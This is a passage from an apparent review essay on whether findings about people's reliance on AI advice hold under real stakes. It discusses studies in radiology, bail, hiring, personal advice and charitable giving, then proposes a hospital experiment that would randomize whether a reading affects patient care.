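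Warnings have not worked well with professionals either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, though no patient depended on those readings. I would treat the effect of explanations and prompts on real professional decisions as unknown, and would not assume that an effect found with crowd workers would go in the same direction in a clinic.

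### When the user bears the consequences

People who ask a chatbot about their own health or career have to live with the result themselves. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied such advice with 2,302 people in the UK. Participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

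These high rates are not evidence of overreliance. The researchers found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. Some participants would have gone for the walk or updated the CV anyway, but nobody recorded what they intended to do before the conversation. The control group also received advice, though on other matters. The two groups' well-being did not differ at the follow-up.

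Luettgau and colleagues also found no measurable sign that people were more selective when more depended on the advice. More than 60% reported following advice with high or very high stakes, and 62% did so for problems of very high severity. The researchers conclude that users did not adjust their reliance to the stakes.

That conclusion is too strong for the data, as the researchers' own cautions imply. They did not randomize the stakes, which would have been hard to do ethically. They had a language model rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, then combined the ratings into one score. In Holstein and colleagues' terms, the score mixes consequences with effort, which should affect people's choices in different ways. The content of the advice may also differ with the stakes. For example, "See a doctor about the chest pain" concerns a grave matter but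 is safe to follow.

People's reports of what they did may also be inaccurate. Participants who remembered a pleasant conversation may have credited the chatbot with things they had already half decided to do. Some surveys are even further from measuring behavior because they ask about intentions. *Tailored to you* (2026), for example, asked chatbot users whether they would act on that day's advice.

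In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real money after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

Maier and colleagues included a comparison group that got no advice, which Luettgau and colleagues did not. The comparison shows how large the gap between liking advice and acting on it can be. Some people may still have acted on the advice, since the average donation could have stayed the same if the AI persuaded some to give more and others to give less. A donation is also a matter of taste, with no right answer that an adviser might know better, so Maier and colleagues measured persuasion more than reliance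 on expertise.

### What else changes outside the laboratory

The studies differ in who pays for a mistake.

| Study | Decision | Who bears an error | What the decider can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | old chest X-rays | nobody else | for some, the chance of a $120 bonus |
| *Automation Bias in Mammography* | mammograms in an experiment | nobody else | perhaps some pride |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | current lung scans | the patient | reputation, a lawsuit |
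| Angelova, Dobbie and Yang | bail | defendants and the public | reputation |
| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | hiring | mainly the employer | standing with the employer |
| Luettgau and colleagues | the user's own life | the user | the outcome itself |
| Maier and colleagues | a donation | the participant and the charity | money |

Sorting the rows by stakes would not show whether higher stakes raise or lower reliance, because nearly everything else also varies between the rows, and much of it affects reliance.

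Professionals often have information that the AI lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, access to the patient's clinical history reduced radiologists' average error by 4%, while the AI received only the X-ray. In a typical loan experiment, the participant and the AI are given the same file. Rejecting advice is therefore more often sensible at work than in the laboratory, and the same rejection rate can reflect good judgment at work but underreliance in the laboratory.

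How common the condition is matters at least as much. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, asked radiologists to read screening mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Suppose an AI catches 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy women. If half of the women have cancer, 95% of its alarms are right, but if only 6 in 1,000 do, that falls to 10%. A radiologist who had rightly learned to doubt alarms in the clinic, and did the same in such an experiment, would seem to rely too little on the AI.

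AI is usually wrong less often in the field than in experiments. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. In the hospitals, the AI and the radiologists disagreed on only 3.3% of scans. If people accept 80% of wrong suggestions, they make 24 errors per 100 cases when 30 suggestions are wrong and 2.4 when 3 are. The rate of overreliance is the same, but the harm is a tenth as large. However, people who almost never see an error may stop looking for them, which would raise the rate of overreliance.

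With feedback, people might learn when to trust the AI. One-off experiments leave this feedback out, but work often provides very little of it too. Only 3.8% of the embolism patients had a repeat scan within a month, and a radiologist may never hear what happened to the rest. Shaw and Nave's participants learned after every puzzle whether they had been right, which is better feedback than most doctors get.

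The effect of workload is harder to judge. Radiologists with long worklists should be more likely to accept the AI's answer. In the embolism data, radiologists rejected 18.5% of positive AI results on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, but the differences between shifts could be due to chance. The types of patients also differ at night.

### Holding everything but the stakes constant

To isolate the effect of stakes, a study has to vary only the consequences of the decision and keep the people, cases, AI, on-screen information, available time and feedback the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the population, task, organizational context and AI system for which their findings should hold. Listing these for both a laboratory study and a field study quickly shows how many differ.

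None of these studies meets the requirement, though Agarwal and colleagues' comes closest. They randomized a bonus while holding everything else constant, but the bonus changed only the radiologists' earnings, and only slightly. They also compared the participants with the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, when treatment depended on the diagnosis. Each group disagreed with the expert panel on 19.4% of the main judgments, and the data rule out a difference between the groups of more than about 3 percentage points.

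This is the best available evidence that professionals try about as hard in an experiment as at work, but it has gaps. The original radiologists worked at Stanford and most participants worked for remote-reading companies, so one group could have made up for less effort with more skill. Over a wider set of findings, the result depends on how one counts reports in which the original radiologist was uncertain. If they count as positive, there is no clear difference. If they count as negative, the participants were wrong 8.6% of the time and the original radiologists 6.5%, a gap too large to be chance.

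More importantly, neither group in this comparison had AI advice, so the comparison can show only classical hypothetical bias. It can't show whether AI advice affects decisions about real patients differently from decisions about hypothetical ones.

A hospital could run the missing experiment, comparing reliance on AI advice with and without real consequences, without putting patients at risk. Two radiologists would read each new scan with the same AI. Before they start, a computer would randomly choose whose reading goes into the patient's record and whose is used only for research, and tell them both. Each would record a first impression before seeing the AI's result. Every patient would get a proper diagnosis, and the two roles would differ only in whether the reading affected the patient's care. Each radiologist would take both roles over many scans, which would remove differences in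 skill from the comparison.

The hospital could not plant errors, so it would have to wait for the AI to make them. If false alarms occur on 1.7% of scans, as the radiologists' judgments in the embolism data suggest, collecting 500 of them would take about 29,000 scans, each read twice. That is nearly half of all the scans that the eight sites produced with AI. Using old cases with planted errors would take far less work, but then nobody's treatment would depend on the reading, as in a laboratory experiment.
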